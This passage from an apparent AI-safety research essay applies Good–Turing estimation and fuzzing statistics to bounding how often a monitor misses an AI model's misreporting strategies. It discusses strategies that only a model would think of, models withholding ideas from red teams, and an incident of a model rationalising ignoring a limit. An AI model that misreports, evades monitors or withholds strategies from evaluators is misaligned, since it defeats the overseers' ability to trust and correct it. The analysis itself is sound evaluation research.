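Writing more examples of each family barely helps. If a red team wrote 1,000 examples in each of 14 families and the monitor caught all 14,000, a developer who treated them as independent would calculate a bound of about 0.02%. But if the monitor's success depends mainly on the family, the effective sample size is still 14, and it may be smaller. If the 14 families fall into five groups, and a monitor that catches one member of a group always catches the others, then *k* is 5 and the bound rises to 45%.

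The red team also needs many more families when the monitor fails. After a single miss, it would need 93 instead of 59 to get the bound below 5%. If the developer then uses the results to repair the monitor, the red team has to start the count again with new families.

### Strategies seen only once

A red team can also estimate how much of its own range it has yet to see. The method comes from statistics. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, explained it with the example of a random sample of *N* animals in which *n*₁ species appear exactly once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is then approximately

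*n*₁ / *N*.

Good credited Alan Turing with the formula, and statisticians call the result the Good–Turing estimate. For a red team, each attempt corresponds to an animal and each strategy to a species. If 12 strategies appear only once in a team's 200 attempts, there is about a 6% chance (12 ÷ 200) that the next attempt will use a strategy the team hasn't used before.

Exactly 12 of the 200 attempts used a strategy that appears in none of the other 199, so 6% of the attempts would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. The method works because the 201st attempt is in almost the same position, which makes its chance of being new about 6% as well.

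Algebra also shows why *n*₁ / *N* estimates the chance that the next attempt uses a new strategy. A strategy with probability *q*(*s*) stays unseen through *N* attempts with probability (1 − *q*(*s*))^*N*, so the expected chance that the next attempt is new is the sum of *q*(*s*) × (1 − *q*(*s*))^*N* over all strategies. The expected value of *n*₁ / *N* is the same sum with *N* − 1 in place of *N*, which is nearly identical when *N* is large. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many strategies there are or how common each one is. Good noted that the method works better the larger *n*₁ is, and with only 12 strategies seen exactly once, chance could easily move the estimate by a couple of percentage points.

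Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to software testing. A fuzzer automatically generates huge numbers of inputs for a program and checks whether any exposes a fault. Testers had no sound way to interpret a run that found nothing, even after a week or a year. Böhme treated each input as an animal and, for example, each path through the program as a species, then ran a fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

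*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies this to a run without errors. The first input to expose an error would belong to a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes an error is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species. Similarly, if the monitor has caught all 200 of the red team's attempts, and it reliably catches strategies it has caught before, the chance that the 201st attempt gets through is at most about 6%.

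Red-teamers don't choose strategies at random, though. The estimate rises when they avoid repeating themselves, because they produce more one-off strategies, and falls when they keep refining one promising trick. Böhme's fuzzer also learned from its earlier attempts and the estimates held up, but a person hunting for novelty may depart much further from random sampling. Models can come closer to it, because a red team can give the same prompt to 200 fresh copies and get 200 independent attempts.

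The estimate also depends on what counts as a separate strategy. If the team counts every small variation, nearly all of its 200 attempts may be one-offs, and the estimate will be close to 100%. If it sorts them into three broad categories, the estimate will probably be zero. A developer therefore needs to set the categories before seeing the results, at a level of detail that affects what the monitor catches. In the Mythos 5 incident, the category "rationalises ignoring a limit" would have been too broad to show that anything was missing.

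Many strategies may remain unseen even when the chance of seeing a new one is low. The 6% could consist of 60 strategies that each turn up once in 1,000 attempts, or 6,000 that each turn up once in 100,000. Efron and Thisted (1976) studied this problem with Shakespeare's vocabulary. From the 31,534 different words in his works, 14,376 of which appear only once, they estimated that he knew at least about 35,000 more, but they could give no upper bound.

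### Strategies from another source

Shakespeare would have known all of those extra words. The counts can't be used to estimate how often a modern writer would use a word that Shakespeare never knew, such as "photograph". Good assumed a random sample from a single population, and Böhme describes the undiscovered species as those within the fuzzer's search space. For a red team, the estimate covers the strategies that the team would eventually produce if it kept working in the same way.

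Let *p*(*s*) be the chance that the model uses strategy *s* when it misreports. The developer needs the total of *p*(*s*) over the strategies that the red team hasn't yet used, but the Good–Turing estimate gives the total of *q*(*s*) over those strategies. If the model is at most three times as likely as the red team to use each strategy, so that *p*(*s*) ≤ 3 × *q*(*s*) for every *s*, then a 6% estimate for the red team means at most 18% for the model. A legitimacy argument would have to support the factor of three. If the model might use even one strategy for which *q*(*s*) is zero, no multiplier is large enough.

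The clean-sweep bound has the same limit. A monitor that catches all 59 independent families drawn from a red team's ideas will probably miss fewer than 5% of the other families the same team would come up with. It might still miss every family that only a model would think of, since missing those would not make it any less likely to catch the 59.

An unimaginative red team gets the most flattering figures. If it repeats the same five tricks throughout its 200 attempts, no strategy appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that its next attempt will be new is zero. The estimate would be correct, since the next attempt will almost certainly be one of the five. For the same reason, a low figure from a group of models with similar ideas may show only that the models are repetitive. Ideas that a model deliberately withholds don't affect the estimate.

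Comparing sources can reveal some of the strategies that a single source leaves out. Suppose a human red team makes 200 attempts, from which the developer estimates that 6% of further attempts would use a strategy not yet on the list. A model then makes 100 attempts. If the model chose from the same strategies as the people, in the same proportions, about six of its attempts would use strategies missing from the human list. If 30 do, the 6% estimate was far too low for this model, though it was reasonable for people, and the developer can learn from those 30 attempts. The developer could also set the new strategies aside to test a monitor built only on the human list.

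If only six were missing, the developer should be somewhat reassured, but less than the estimate alone would justify. Language models learn from human writing, including published research on deception and monitoring, so people and models may overlook some of the same strategies. The model may also propose strategies to a red team that differ from those it would use in deployment. Real incidents are more direct evidence of how it behaves in deployment, but there are far too few of them for either calculation.
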